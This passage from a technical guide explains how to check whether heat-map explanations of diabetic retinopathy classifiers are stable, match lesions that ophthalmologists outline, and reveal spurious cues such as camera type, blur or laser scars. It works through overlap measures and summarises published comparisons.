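The remaining check is whether the map stays the same when the photograph changes in unimportant ways. The engineer can shift the photograph by a few pixels, brighten it slightly or save it with different compression, then compare the new score and map with the old ones. After a shift, the engineer should shift the new map back by the same amount before comparing. If the map changes but the score does not, the attribution method is probably unstable. If both change, the classifier itself is sensitive to details that should not matter, which is a more serious problem for the clinic.

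Göller and colleagues measured this kind of stability on everyday photographs, using 90 versions of three networks at different stages of training. VGG16's Grad-CAM maps were the most concentrated, but they also changed the most when the picture changed slightly. Maps from ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most modern of the three, were the most stable and the least concentrated. For VGG16 and ResNet50, the maps became less stable as the networks became more accurate. These results may not hold for fundus photographs, but they are another reason not to assume that a concentrated map is reliable.

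This check can also be done by retraining the classifier, which takes more computation. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) did this in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that classifiers also detect in fundus photographs. They trained five copies of each of four networks and made saliency maps with nine methods. Each copy left out a different fifth of the training photographs, so any two copies shared three quarters of their training data. The maps from copies of the same network agreed only to some extent.

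A map can be repeatable without being faithful. An edge detector, for example, gives the same result for every copy of a classifier because it ignores the classifier. Disagreement between copies does not prove a fault either, because two copies can reach similar scores by relying on different cues, and faithful maps would then differ.

Deletion can distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose the developer in the invented case trains five new copies, which all score the left eye between 0.74 and 0.86. All five maps highlight the patch beside the macula, but only two highlight the border. The engineer then fills the border patches and runs each copy again. If the score falls for those two copies but stays about the same for the other three, the maps differ because the copies rely on different things. If it stays about the same for all five, the highlighting at the border in the two maps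 is probably an artefact of the method. The clinic's own classifier needs the same test, because it may have learned a cue that none of the new copies did.

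## Comparing the highlighted areas with lesions marked by ophthalmologists

Researchers can also compare a heat map with the lesions that ophthalmologists outline in the same photograph. A program calculates how well the highlighted areas match the outlines.

A good match between the highlighted areas and the marked lesions shows only that the map is plausible. A poor match is harder to interpret because the cause may be the map, the classifier or the ophthalmologists' outlines.

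### Four measures of the match

The most common measure is the Dice coefficient. Someone first picks a threshold and treats every pixel above it as highlighted. If M is the set of highlighted pixels and L is the set of lesion pixels, then

Dice = 2 × |M ∩ L| / (|M| + |L|)

where |M ∩ L| is the number of pixels in both sets. Dice is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared pixels by all the pixels in either set:

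IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose a map highlights 2,000 pixels, the lesions cover 300, and 150 pixels are in both.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lesion area that is highlighted | 150 / 300 | 0.50 |
| Share of the highlighted area that is lesion | 150 / 2,000 | 0.075 |
| Dice | 2 × 150 / (2,000 + 300) | 0.13 |
| IoU | 150 / (2,000 + 300 − 150) | 0.07 |

The map covers half the lesion area, but Dice is only 0.13 because the map is almost seven times as large as the lesions. A map of the same size that covered all 300 lesion pixels would still have a Dice of only 0.26. For a single photograph, IoU adds no information because it equals Dice / (2 − Dice).

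A Dice of 0.13 can also be well above chance. On an image 224 pixels wide, the retina fills about 39,400 pixels. If 2,000 highlighted pixels were scattered over it at random, about 15 would fall on the lesions, giving a Dice of 0.01.

Both measures give very low values in mild disease. In the invented case, the possible microaneurysm might cover 20 pixels of an image 512 pixels wide. A 2,000-pixel map that included the whole dot would have a Dice score of 0.02. If the ophthalmologist decided that the dot was an artefact, no lesion pixels would remain, and every map of that eye would score 0.

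The pointing game counts a hit if the map's brightest pixel lies inside a marked lesion, and the score is the percentage of photographs with a hit. The size of the highlighted area doesn't affect the score, so a map whose brightest pixel is on an exudate counts as a hit even if everything else it highlights is on the border. Hits are also hard to get with a coarse grid. Smoothing tends to put the brightest pixel near the middle of a cell, so if the microaneurysm is in the corner of that cell, the map is scored as a miss.

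Van Craenendonck and colleagues designed a more forgiving measure, the Explainability Consistency Score (ECS). They divide the photograph into a 10 by 10 grid and give each cell a lesion total:

lesion total = 1 × haemorrhage pixels + 1.05 × hard exudate pixels + 5.77 × soft exudate pixels + 46.97 × microaneurysm pixels

The weights compensate for size. Microaneurysms made up only 1% of the marked pixels in their photographs, while haemorrhages made up 47%, so without weights the earliest sign of DR would hardly count. The program also adds up the heat map's values in each cell. It then takes the 15 cells with the highest lesion totals and the 15 with the highest heat map totals, and calculates

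ECS = shared cells / min(15, number of cells with any lesion)

If an eye has lesions in only six cells and four of them are among the map's top 15, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Picking 15 of the 100 cells at random would give about 0.15 on average. The score treats coarse and fine maps alike, but it cannot show whether a map marks a lesion or healthy retina a millimetre away in the same cell.

### Early comparisons

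The first two large comparisons for DR, from 2020 and 2022, used networks that are now old. Both relied on the Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD), which has 81 photographs with outlined microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates and soft exudates.

Van Craenendonck and colleagues trained three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) on about 68,000 EyePACS photographs and used ten attribution methods to make heat maps of the IDRiD photographs. The 30 combinations of network and method had average ECS values from 0.21 to 0.51, all significantly better than a random map. Grad-CAM on VGG16 scored highest, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.55.

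These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the Grad-CAM layer and the version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) using the same 54 photographs they scored. The best-scoring combination still reached 0.48 on the other 27 photographs, so the choice of settings explains little of its result. The researchers did not report scores on those 27 for the other combinations.

The scores depended on the network as well as the method. With most methods, VGG16's maps scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than those of the other two networks, although VGG16 was no better at grading. The best combination of method and network also varied by lesion. The highest score for soft exudates was only 0.29, from SmoothGrad on ResNet50, while Guided Backpropagation on the same network gave the highest score for microaneurysms, 0.42.

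Even the winning combination had clear failures. In one of its two worst photographs, the map gave no weight to a large haemorrhage. In the other, which had only a few small lesions, the map covered several of them but also highlighted cells where the specialists had marked nothing. The second photograph is closer to the invented case.

Ayhan and colleagues compared 14 methods, mainly on ResNet50 and InceptionV3, using networks they had trained to separate grade 0 from grades 1 to 4. They trained five copies of each network and averaged the copies' heat maps. Their version of Dice needs no threshold, because it uses the brightness R_i of each pixel (from 0 to 1) directly. With S_i equal to 1 on a lesion and 0 elsewhere,

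Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ R_i S_i / (Σ R_i² + Σ S_i²)

A lower loss is better. Brightness affects the loss even when the highlighted area stays the same. In the example with 2,000 highlighted pixels, the loss is 0.87 if they are all at full brightness and 0.81 if they are all at half brightness. Ayhan and colleagues therefore chose, for each method and network, the display setting that made the highlighted areas best match the ophthalmologists' markings. The comparison shows each method at its best, with settings that a clinic could not find without marked lesions of its own.

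Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad matched the markings significantly better than the other 12 methods, and DeconvNet was the worst. The method, the network and their combination all had significant effects, so a method that works well on one network may be a poor choice for another. In a repeat of the comparison on the newer EfficientNet, the LRP methods did worst.

Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad had similar scores, but their maps looked quite different. Guided Backpropagation almost always highlighted lesions, while SmoothGrad covered fewer lesions and often highlighted vessels and the optic disc. A doctor would probably strongly prefer one map over the other. The scores were similar partly because the tuned display setting enlarged the marks around small lesions, which reduced Guided Backpropagation's lead.

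### Equally trained networks, different lesions

The five copies of ResNet50 had similar accuracy on outside photographs, between 84.2% and 85.9%. All five correctly detected DR in one of the published examples, but their Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted different lesions. In one area of the retina, two maps highlighted haemorrhages, a microaneurysm and a soft exudate. The other three did not highlight the soft exudate, and one of these highlighted only the microaneurysm there.

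If the maps are faithful, a classifier does not need to use any particular lesion to predict correctly. Its map can then score low against a complete set of lesion outlines even when nothing is wrong with the classifier or the map. Ayhan and colleagues found that the map averaged over five networks covered more of the lesions than the single maps did. But the averaged map explains the networks' combined prediction, so a clinic with a single classifier cannot use it to find out which lesions that classifier used.

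Ayhan and colleagues also used the ophthalmologists' markings in a deletion test. They divided each photograph into 64 patches and ranked them by the number of marked lesion pixels. They then replaced the patches with random noise in that order, four at a time. They compared how much the score fell with how much it fell when they ordered the patches by each attribution method or at random.

Removing the patches where ophthalmologists had marked the most lesions lowered the score about as fast as removing patches in the order given by most of the heat maps. This is better evidence that the networks relied on lesions than any Dice value, because it measures the effect on the score. The evidence is still fairly coarse, because each patch was an eighth of the image wide and most of the eyes had widespread disease, so a patch could contain several lesions and much else.

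After tuning, SmoothGrad tied for first place on overlap, but it had the worst average result of the 14 methods in the deletion test. On average, deleting the patches it ranked highest affected the networks less than deleting the patches other methods chose. Guided Backpropagation came first on average in the deletion test too, though its lead over several methods and over the ophthalmologists' markings was not significant.

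### A foundation model in 2026

Verma and colleagues repeated the overlap test in August 2026 with DINOv2, a foundation model, which is a network that has already learned general visual features from a very large collection of images. They adapted it to detect DR and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient instead of multiplying the whole map by its average gradient.

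They used 49 IDRiD photographs in which the network had correctly detected DR. Only 26 of these had marked soft exudates.

| Lesions | Dice, Grad-CAM | Dice, HiResCAM | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0% | 2% |
| Haemorrhages | 0.08 | 0.07 | 8% | 10% |
| Hard exudates | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2% | 2% |
| Soft exudates | 0.02 | 0.04 | 4% | 4% |
| All four together | 0.13 | 0.13 | 12% | 16% |

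The average IoU for all lesions together was 0.07 with both methods. In the pointing game, the brightest spot fell on a lesion in six photographs with Grad-CAM and in eight with HiResCAM. In only two photographs did it fall on a lesion with both methods. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, so the study gives no reason to prefer either.

The Dice of 0.13 equals the value in the worked example, so it could come from maps that cover half the lesion area. The pointing game results make this less plausible, since the brightest spot missed every marked lesion in more than 80% of the photographs. Verma and colleagues do not report how often a random point would hit a lesion, which would help show how much better than chance the maps are.

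Some of the poor match may come from the classifier. Its training data, a public collection called ODIR, had one DR label per patient, which Verma and colleagues applied to both eyes, so a healthy eye counted as diseased if the other eye had DR. The network's AUROC was 0.76 on held-out ODIR photographs and 0.91 on APTOS. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study also used small images, one training run and a 16 by 16 grid, so the low overlap does not show that foundation models in general ignore lesions.

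The three comparisons used different measures, so the drop from 0.51 in 2020 to 0.13 in 2026 does not mean heat maps have got worse. The comparisons are also not independent, because all three drew on the same 81 IDRiD photographs. Most of those eyes had moderate or worse disease. Of the 54 photographs Van Craenendonck and colleagues used for their main results, only one was grade 1.

All the IDRiD photographs with outlined lesions are of eyes with DR, so none of the three studies could examine what a heat map looks like when a classifier flags a healthy eye. The ophthalmologist in the invented case suspects a similar error.

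### The mixed record of Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation's maps agreed well with ophthalmologists' markings, but in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments its maps barely changed when they randomized the network's weights. A method that highlights sharp details could match the markings regardless of what the network had learned, because microaneurysms and small exudates are among the sharpest details in a fundus photograph.

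Ayhan and colleagues suggest that the method also separates classes badly because its maps depend mostly on the convolutional layers, which detect patterns, and much less on the final layers, which assign the class. But their results suggest that the method does more than detect edges. Its maps differed between the five copies of ResNet50, and they mostly highlighted lesions even though vessels have long, sharp edges. What the networks had learned therefore seems to have affected the maps, at least in these examples.

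As a further control, an engineer could scramble the classifier's weights, make new Guided Backpropagation maps, and compare them with the same lesion markings. If the average Dice were 0.25 with the trained weights and 0.22 with random ones, most of the match would have nothing to do with training. If random weights gave 0.03 instead, the match would be much more convincing. Ayhan and colleagues did not report this control, and their random comparison in the deletion test does not replace it, because a random ranking doesn't follow the edges in the photograph.

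Guided Backpropagation is more useful for finding small lesions than for determining why a classifier referred a patient, at least until someone runs it on that classifier. An ophthalmologist can check whether a highlighted dot is a lesion by looking at it. Testing whether the dot raised the score to 0.81 requires a separate step, such as replacing the dot with healthy retina and rescoring the image.

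### Ophthalmologists mark different pixels

Dice scores are calculated as if the ophthalmologists' outlines were correct, but two ophthalmologists can outline the lesions in the same photograph very differently. In *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy*, Mihai and Groza (2025) had an expert and a resident mark lesions while trying out an annotation tool. They report the Dice score between the two doctors' markings for two photographs, one where the markings look similar and one where they look less similar.

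| Lesions | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Hard exudates | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Haemorrhages | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Microaneurysms | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Soft exudates | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Two photographs and two doctors are too few to estimate human agreement in general, but they show that a Dice of 1 is an unrealistic target for a heat map. The averages in this table weight the four lesion types equally. The same average for Verma and colleagues' maps is 0.04 for Grad-CAM and 0.05 for HiResCAM, still well below the two doctors' agreement on the second photograph.

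Part of the disagreement comes from small differences in position, which lower Dice more when the lesion is small. Suppose two doctors mark the same microaneurysm as a square of 3 by 3 pixels, but one square is a pixel lower and a pixel further right. The squares share four pixels, so Dice is 8/18, or 0.44, even though the doctors agree about the disease. For a lesion of 30 by 30 pixels, the same shift would give a Dice of 0.93.

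Researchers who combine several doctors' markings must choose how much agreement to require. *Retinal Microaneurysms Detection using Local Convergence Index Features* (2017) describes this choice for the DIARETDB1 dataset, which four experts had marked. Because the experts disagreed, a region counted as a microaneurysm only if agreement was above 75%, which left 182 microaneurysms. A looser rule would have kept more marks, and a heat map that highlighted one of those extra marks would have had one fewer error counted against it.

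The marking software doctors use also affects the outlines. *MAPLES-DR* (Lepetit-Aimon, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) describes how seven retina specialists marked 198 photographs from a public French dataset. To save time, they corrected outlines that a segmentation program had drawn for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. They erased more than half of the program's haemorrhages and 40% of its microaneurysms. Even so, about three quarters of the pixels in the final lesion markings came from the program.

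The specialists also tended to leave the drawing brush at its default width of 10 pixels when marking small lesions. The dataset therefore contained abnormally many lesions of exactly that size until Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues added a pressure-sensitive brush for specialists who used a graphics tablet.

A more serious problem for judging heat maps is that doctors can miss lesions altogether. When the specialists used the marking software's tools to even out the lighting and raise the contrast, they found microaneurysms in half of the photographs originally graded healthy, enough to regrade those photographs as mild DR. A heat map that had highlighted those microaneurysms would have looked wrong under the original grades.

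Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues warn that enhancement changes the retina's colours, which can make it harder to tell a microaneurysm from a haemorrhage or a speck of dust. In the invented case, the ophthalmologist could use the enhanced image to search the bright patch for faint lesions, but should return to the original colours before deciding what the dot is.

### Wider outlines, another winner

Datasets also follow different marking styles. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues note that IDRiD and another public dataset, DDR, have precise outlines of single lesions, while FGADR and the Retinal Lesions dataset mostly have outlines around whole clusters. *Multi-style conversion for semantic segmentation of lesions in fundus images* (2024) describes a dataset's style by the average size of the marked lesions and their number per photograph, for each lesion type. *Cross-Dataset Generalization For Retinal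 Lesions Segmentation* (2024) compared these two quantities across five datasets and found particularly noticeable differences for exudates and microaneurysms.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the prototype grader, measured the lesion markings in 150 photographs from each of three datasets, after resizing the photographs to a width of 1,280 pixels. The median microaneurysm marking covered 12 square pixels in DDR, 21 in IDRiD and 78 in FGADR. Differences between patients might explain some of this more than sixfold range, but the way the annotators drew the lesions probably explains much of it. The median haemorrhage marking was almost the same size in IDRiD and FGADR, at 143 and 138 square pixels.

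They then tested whether the size of the markings could change which explanation looked better. They widened the microaneurysm markings in DDR and IDRiD by up to 12 pixels on every side, without changing the heat maps. One set of maps came from their prototype grader and the other from Grad-CAM on an ordinary classifier. They scored the maps by AUROC, here the probability that a small area with a marked microaneurysm gets a higher value than one without.

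| Dataset | Widening | Prototype grader | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR | None | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| DDR | 3 pixels | 0.773 | 0.837 |
| DDR | 12 pixels | 0.641 | 0.826 |
| IDRiD | None | 0.859 | 0.624 |
| IDRiD | 6 pixels | 0.747 | 0.611 |
| IDRiD | 12 pixels | 0.672 | 0.604 |

On DDR, the prototype grader scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM with the original markings, but clearly lower when the markings were widened by only 3 pixels. The classifiers, photographs and maps stayed the same. The prototype grader's maps highlight mainly small spots, so the wider markings include many pixels that its maps leave dark. Grad-CAM highlights broader areas, which are more likely to cover the added pixels.

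Three pixels is a realistic difference between datasets. A round marking of 12 square pixels has a radius of about 2 pixels. Adding 3 pixels all round increases its area to about 77 square pixels, almost exactly the median in FGADR (assuming Zhang and colleagues widened the markings at the same image size). A researcher who had only DDR photographs marked in FGADR's style might therefore have concluded that Grad-CAM was the better explanation.

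The order did not change on IDRiD, where the prototype grader started with a much larger lead. Marking size can decide a close comparison, but some comparisons are still meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the large markings in FGADR and instead gave each small area of the map the highest value found within four areas of it, so that highlighting close to a lesion also counted. The prototype grader's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72 for microaneurysms and from 0.71 to 0.91 for hard exudates. It then scored higher than Grad-CAM on microaneurysms, hard exudates and soft exudates, but still scored lower on haemorrhages.

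The new scores are due partly to the tolerance for near misses and partly to the program leaving out lesion-free areas close to a lesion, which made the comparison easier. Haemorrhage markings were about as large in FGADR as in IDRiD, so marking size is unlikely to explain the prototype grader's weak results on FGADR. Some of the mismatch between its highlighted areas and the marked lesions may be real.

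### Reasons for a mismatch

A Dice value combines two kinds of error with different causes. A map can highlight retina with no marked lesion, or it can fail to highlight a marked lesion. Reporting the two shares separately, as in the first two rows of the worked example, shows which kind of error dominates.

A lesion may be dark on the map because the classifier's output does not depend on it. Ayhan and colleagues trained their networks only to detect whether an eye had any DR, and a few small lesions are enough for that. Suppose an eye has 40 lesions of equal size and the output depends on only eight of them. A perfectly faithful map would highlight only those eight, so its Dice would be 2 × 8 / (8 + 40), or 0.33. An engineer can check whether the other 32 affect the score by filling them with healthy retina, all at once in case they provide the same evidence as each other. If the score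 hardly changes, the map is correct to show them as dark.

The invented case shows the other kind of mismatch, because the map highlights a patch and a border where the ophthalmologist sees little or nothing. The map may be poor. If filling in the highlighted areas leaves the score at about 0.81, those areas did not produce the score, and the ophthalmologist's objection applies to the attribution method.

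The map may also have highlighted a lesion that the ophthalmologist overlooked. In one of Ayhan and colleagues' photographs, the heat maps highlighted two haemorrhages that the IDRiD specialists had not outlined. They also studied cross-sectional scans of eyes with macular degeneration, another retinal disease. One expert had graded two of these scans as inactive, but a second expert found tiny pockets of fluid in them while marking the pixels, and the heat maps showed some evidence in and around those pockets. The clinic could therefore ask another ophthalmologist to mark the left eye without seeing the heat map, since seeing the bright patch may make someone more inclined to find a lesion there.

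The remaining explanation is that the classifier uses something other than lesions, which is not always a fault. In the macular degeneration scans, the networks' score kept falling after Ayhan and colleagues had removed the marked fluid, apparently because the networks also used the shape of the fovea, the centre of the macula. The experts had not marked the fovea, but fluid changes its shape, so the cue makes medical sense. A camera notch or a bright rim left by image processing has no such medical justification. If filling the border in the invented case lowers the score and a second ophthalmologist finds no lesion there, the developer has good reason to suspect that the classifier uses a cue like the notch or rim.

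## Testing whether the classifier relies on a spurious cue

In the invented case, the bright border on the heat map may mean that the classifier relies on a spurious cue, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The most reliable tests alter the suspected cue and measure how the predictions change, so a developer first needs to know which cues are likely in fundus photographs and how each comes to predict the label.

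### Cameras, clinics and marks

Hospital eye clinics see sicker patients than screening services do, and the two often use different cameras. When they do, the type of camera predicts how likely a patient is to have the disease. *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of about 55,000 photographs from more than 20 Chinese hospitals, taken with five brands of camera. Referable DR was present in about 32% of the photographs from the most common brand, and in 38%, 55%, 64% and 65% of those from the other four.

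Suppose a classifier learns only to recognise the camera. A test set has 1,000 photographs from a brand for which 32% of photographs are positive and 1,000 from a brand for which 65% are. The classifier gives every photograph from the first brand one score and every photograph from the second a higher one. Its AUROC would be 0.67 across the whole test set, even though it ignores lesions, and 0.5 within either brand. A developer who knows which camera took each photograph can therefore look for this shortcut by comparing the pooled AUROC with the AUROC for each camera. The gap would be smaller if the classifier used both lesions and the camera.

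A clinic may also be identifiable from how it crops or compresses its photographs, from a notch at the edge or text in the corner left by its camera, or from dust on the lens that appears in the same place in every photograph. These features are unrelated to diabetes, but they predict the label when disease is more or less common at that clinic, or when its graders draw the boundaries between grades differently.

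A change of camera can also cause errors when the classifier has not learned a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on EyePACS photographs from one brand of camera, its QWK was 0.877 on that brand and between 0.737 and 0.811 on four others. The network could not have learned to use the brand as a cue, because all its training photographs came from the same one. The lesions probably looked different in the other brands' photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a different white balance can make dust look like a small haemorrhage, and that a difference in sharpness can make it harder to tell hard exudates from drusen, yellowish deposits that are not a sign of DR.

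### Blur and poor exposure

Advanced DR can spoil a photograph, for example when blood in the gel of the eye clouds the view. In *From discarding to leveraging*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2026) call the resulting association between poor image quality and severe DR "quality-severity coupling". They compared the share of referable DR in good photographs with the share in photographs that a screening service would normally reject for poor quality.

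| Dataset | Source of the quality ratings | Referable DR, good photographs | Referable DR, rejected photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeQ (part of EyePACS) | People | 17.4% | 27.8% |
| DDR | A neural network | 28.6% | 81.9% |

The association is much stronger in DDR, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the variety of its 147 hospitals. But the network that rated the DDR photographs may also have rated some as poor quality because they showed signs of severe disease. It and two other networks all gave the same rating to 80.7% of the photographs. This is only weak evidence that the ratings are correct, because all three networks learned from the same rated photographs and could make the same mistakes. On a separate set rated by experts, the first network's ratings matched the experts' 63% of the time. The 81.9% is therefore less certain than the EyeQ figures.

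Blur is only partly a spurious cue, because it can come from bleeding inside the eye, which is a consequence of the disease. It can also come from a cataract, a small pupil or a patient who moved, and in those cases it is weak evidence about the retina. A classifier that raises its score for any blurred photograph will refer some healthy people, and it may also miss disease in unusually sharp photographs.

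Pan and colleagues designed a grader to use image quality in deciding how much weight to give fine detail. When they shuffled the quality information as a control, its QWK on DDR was 0.749 instead of 0.823, so the grader did use quality. It was slightly more accurate on rejected DDR photographs (82.2%) than on good ones (80.8%), which they attribute to the part of the network that handles large-scale patterns. Another possible reason is that poor quality alone strongly predicts a high grade in this dataset, and an accuracy figure cannot distinguish between these explanations.

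Removing all the poor photographs would be a bad remedy, since it would remove many of the patients who most need a specialist.

Quality also varies with the camera, so the two cues overlap. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, used a Brazilian dataset in which 18.6% of photographs from a Nikon camera were inadequate, compared with 8.8% from a Canon. Most of the gap came from photographs that did not show the required area of the retina, and focus and lighting hardly differed between the cameras.

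### Laser scars

Laser treatment for proliferative DR leaves many small round scars, pale or darkly pigmented, across the outer retina. The scars are strong evidence of past severe disease, but they do not show whether it is active now. A successfully treated eye may have neither the new vessels nor the bleeding that define grade 4.

How treatment scars affect a classifier depends on the instructions its graders followed. If they gave every treated eye grade 4, the classifier could learn to raise its grade for scars. If they graded only the active lesions, many scarred eyes would have lower grades, and the classifier might learn to lower its grade for scars. It could then miss new vessels that grew back after treatment.

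Scars are reasonable evidence that a patient has had severe DR and needs continued care, but they are a spurious cue if the clinic wants the score to measure active disease. A developer can test whether the classifier relies on scars by using only treated eyes, some of which specialists have judged to have active disease and some not. If the scores depend mainly on the scars, they will barely distinguish the two groups, and the AUROC will be close to 0.5.

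### When a heat map exposes a cue

A heat map can reveal a cue that has a definite location, is present in the photograph, and looks out of place to the reader. A notch at the edge meets all three conditions. A laser scar also has a location, but an ophthalmologist would probably consider it sensible to highlight.

Blur and colour have no specific location in a photograph, so the map can't point to them directly. If a classifier responds to blur, the map may highlight the vessels because blurring changes their edges, and the doctor would have no reason to think of blur. A classifier can also respond to the absence of a cue. If it gives low scores to photographs without the notch, those photographs have nothing at the edge for a doctor to notice.

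In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations reveal spurious cues by adding such cues to images. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. One classifier sorted hand X-rays by bone maturity. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to its training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

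The researchers then checked that the classifier relied on the cue by adding it to images from other groups. They counted the classifier as relying on the cue if its prediction changed to the group linked with the cue for more than 85% of these images. In normal classifiers, used for comparison, the figure was below 10% for every cue.

The study tested three types of explanation: heat maps from four methods, TCAV, which measures the classifier's response to named concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays. The similarity index is close to 0 for unrelated random images and 1 for identical ones, and the ideal map highlights only the tag.

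| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal map and map of a classifier that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ideal map and map of a normal classifier, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps of the two classifiers, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the classifier relies on it, which helps someone who already suspects the tag. But the second row shows that they also highlight it when the classifier doesn't rely on it. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map matched the tag slightly better for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted mark is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier relies on it, but not proof that it does.

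The third row covers a user who does not know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Guided Backpropagation's maps were nearly the same for both classifiers, so they would not have raised suspicion. The other methods' maps differed more, but a hospital usually has no normal classifier to compare with its own.

None of the heat map methods reliably revealed the blurred background. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, with no false alarms, when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those cues specifically. It detected blur poorly even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for the two classifiers were statistically indistinguishable. The list of influential training images was also useful only to someone who knew the cue and chose an image that contained it.

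They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some were told about possible spurious cues and others were not. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a cue:

| Explanation | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
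| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had TCAV and knew about the cues tended to reject the faulty classifier.

### A program that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain evidence of a cue that people miss. They also criticised the similarity scores. In one check, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for a known cue, compared with 1.000 for a perfect explanation.

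They replaced the human reader with a program. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The program learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then predicted which of the remaining networks relied on the cue. The accuracy of these predictions is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

On simple pictures of shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the cue, the program scored 0.72 to 0.83 from heat maps and 0.80 to 0.89 from influential training images. It scored 0.84 to 0.90 from heat maps of pictures in the affected class that did not contain the cue. The maps therefore carried traces of the cue even where Adebayo and colleagues had expected a user to notice nothing.

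An unknown cue would still be hard to find in a clinic. The program had learned from 70 networks with exactly that cue, so someone had to know the cue well enough to plant it. Toy shapes are also much simpler than retinas, and Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often cannot perceive the information. Given both studies, an ophthalmologist who looks at one heat map has little chance of discovering a cue that nobody suspects, so direct tests matter.

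### Masking the retina or its surroundings

With the whole retina blacked out and only the border and surround visible, a DR classifier should be unable to tell diseased eyes from healthy ones. If its AUROC on such photographs is clearly above 0.5, the border and surround carry information about the label, and the classifier responds to it.

A developer can also train a new network on photographs with the retina removed. If this network performs well, the cue exists in the data, but the original classifier may not use it. The new network can still help identify possible cues, and training it avoids having to test the original classifier on photographs with the retina missing, which were absent from its training data.

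Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test in *Mask of truth*. They trained a network on whole chest X-rays to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they hid the lungs and 0.47 when they showed only the lungs. The lung outline may have cut off some relevant areas, so this gap is not clear evidence of shortcut learning. When they showed a rectangle around the lungs, which included nearby structures, the AUROC rose to 0.91.

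They also studied glaucoma in 1,345 fundus photographs. Doctors diagnose it mainly from the optic disc, so a network should do badly without the disc. It did, as these results for networks trained and tested on the same type of image show:

| Visible area | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

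However, the mask itself can become a cue. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for only one group, healthy or glaucoma, even a slight enlargement raised the disc-only network's AUROC to 1.0, because the size of the visible area revealed the group. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, but a network trained on discs cut out along their edges can easily learn to use it.

DR lesions can appear anywhere on the retina, so a DR test needs a mask that covers all of it. The developer should use the same circle, slightly larger than the largest retina, for every photograph. If the mask followed each retina's edge, its shape would still identify the camera. This circle may also cover part of the border, so a result near 0.5 does not rule out a cue that touches the retina.

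The opposite mask keeps the retina and hides its surroundings. If accuracy stays the same, it does not depend on the surroundings. A drop is harder to interpret, because the mask may have hidden lesions near the edge of the retina.

### Adding and removing the cue

A paired test compares two versions of the same photograph, one with the suspected cue and one without. The patient, the lesions and the camera stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the edit. Over N photographs, the average size of the change is

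sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ |p(photograph with the cue) − p(photograph without it)|

The developer should also report the average change with its sign. A cue that raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2 has a sensitivity of 0.2 but an average change of 0.

The engineer needs a control edit, as in the deletion test. If a copied notch raises the score by 0.15 and a grey patch of the same size in the same place raises it by 0.14, the notch itself probably matters little.

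The paired test also works for cues that a heat map cannot locate. An engineer can blur sharp photographs of healthy eyes, darken them or give them the colour balance of another camera. Blurring hides small lesions, so it should lower the score or leave it unchanged. If the score rises, the classifier may have learned that blurred photographs usually come from sick patients. Artificial blur differs from the haze of a cataract or a haemorrhage, so a classifier that does not respond to the blur may still respond to the haze.

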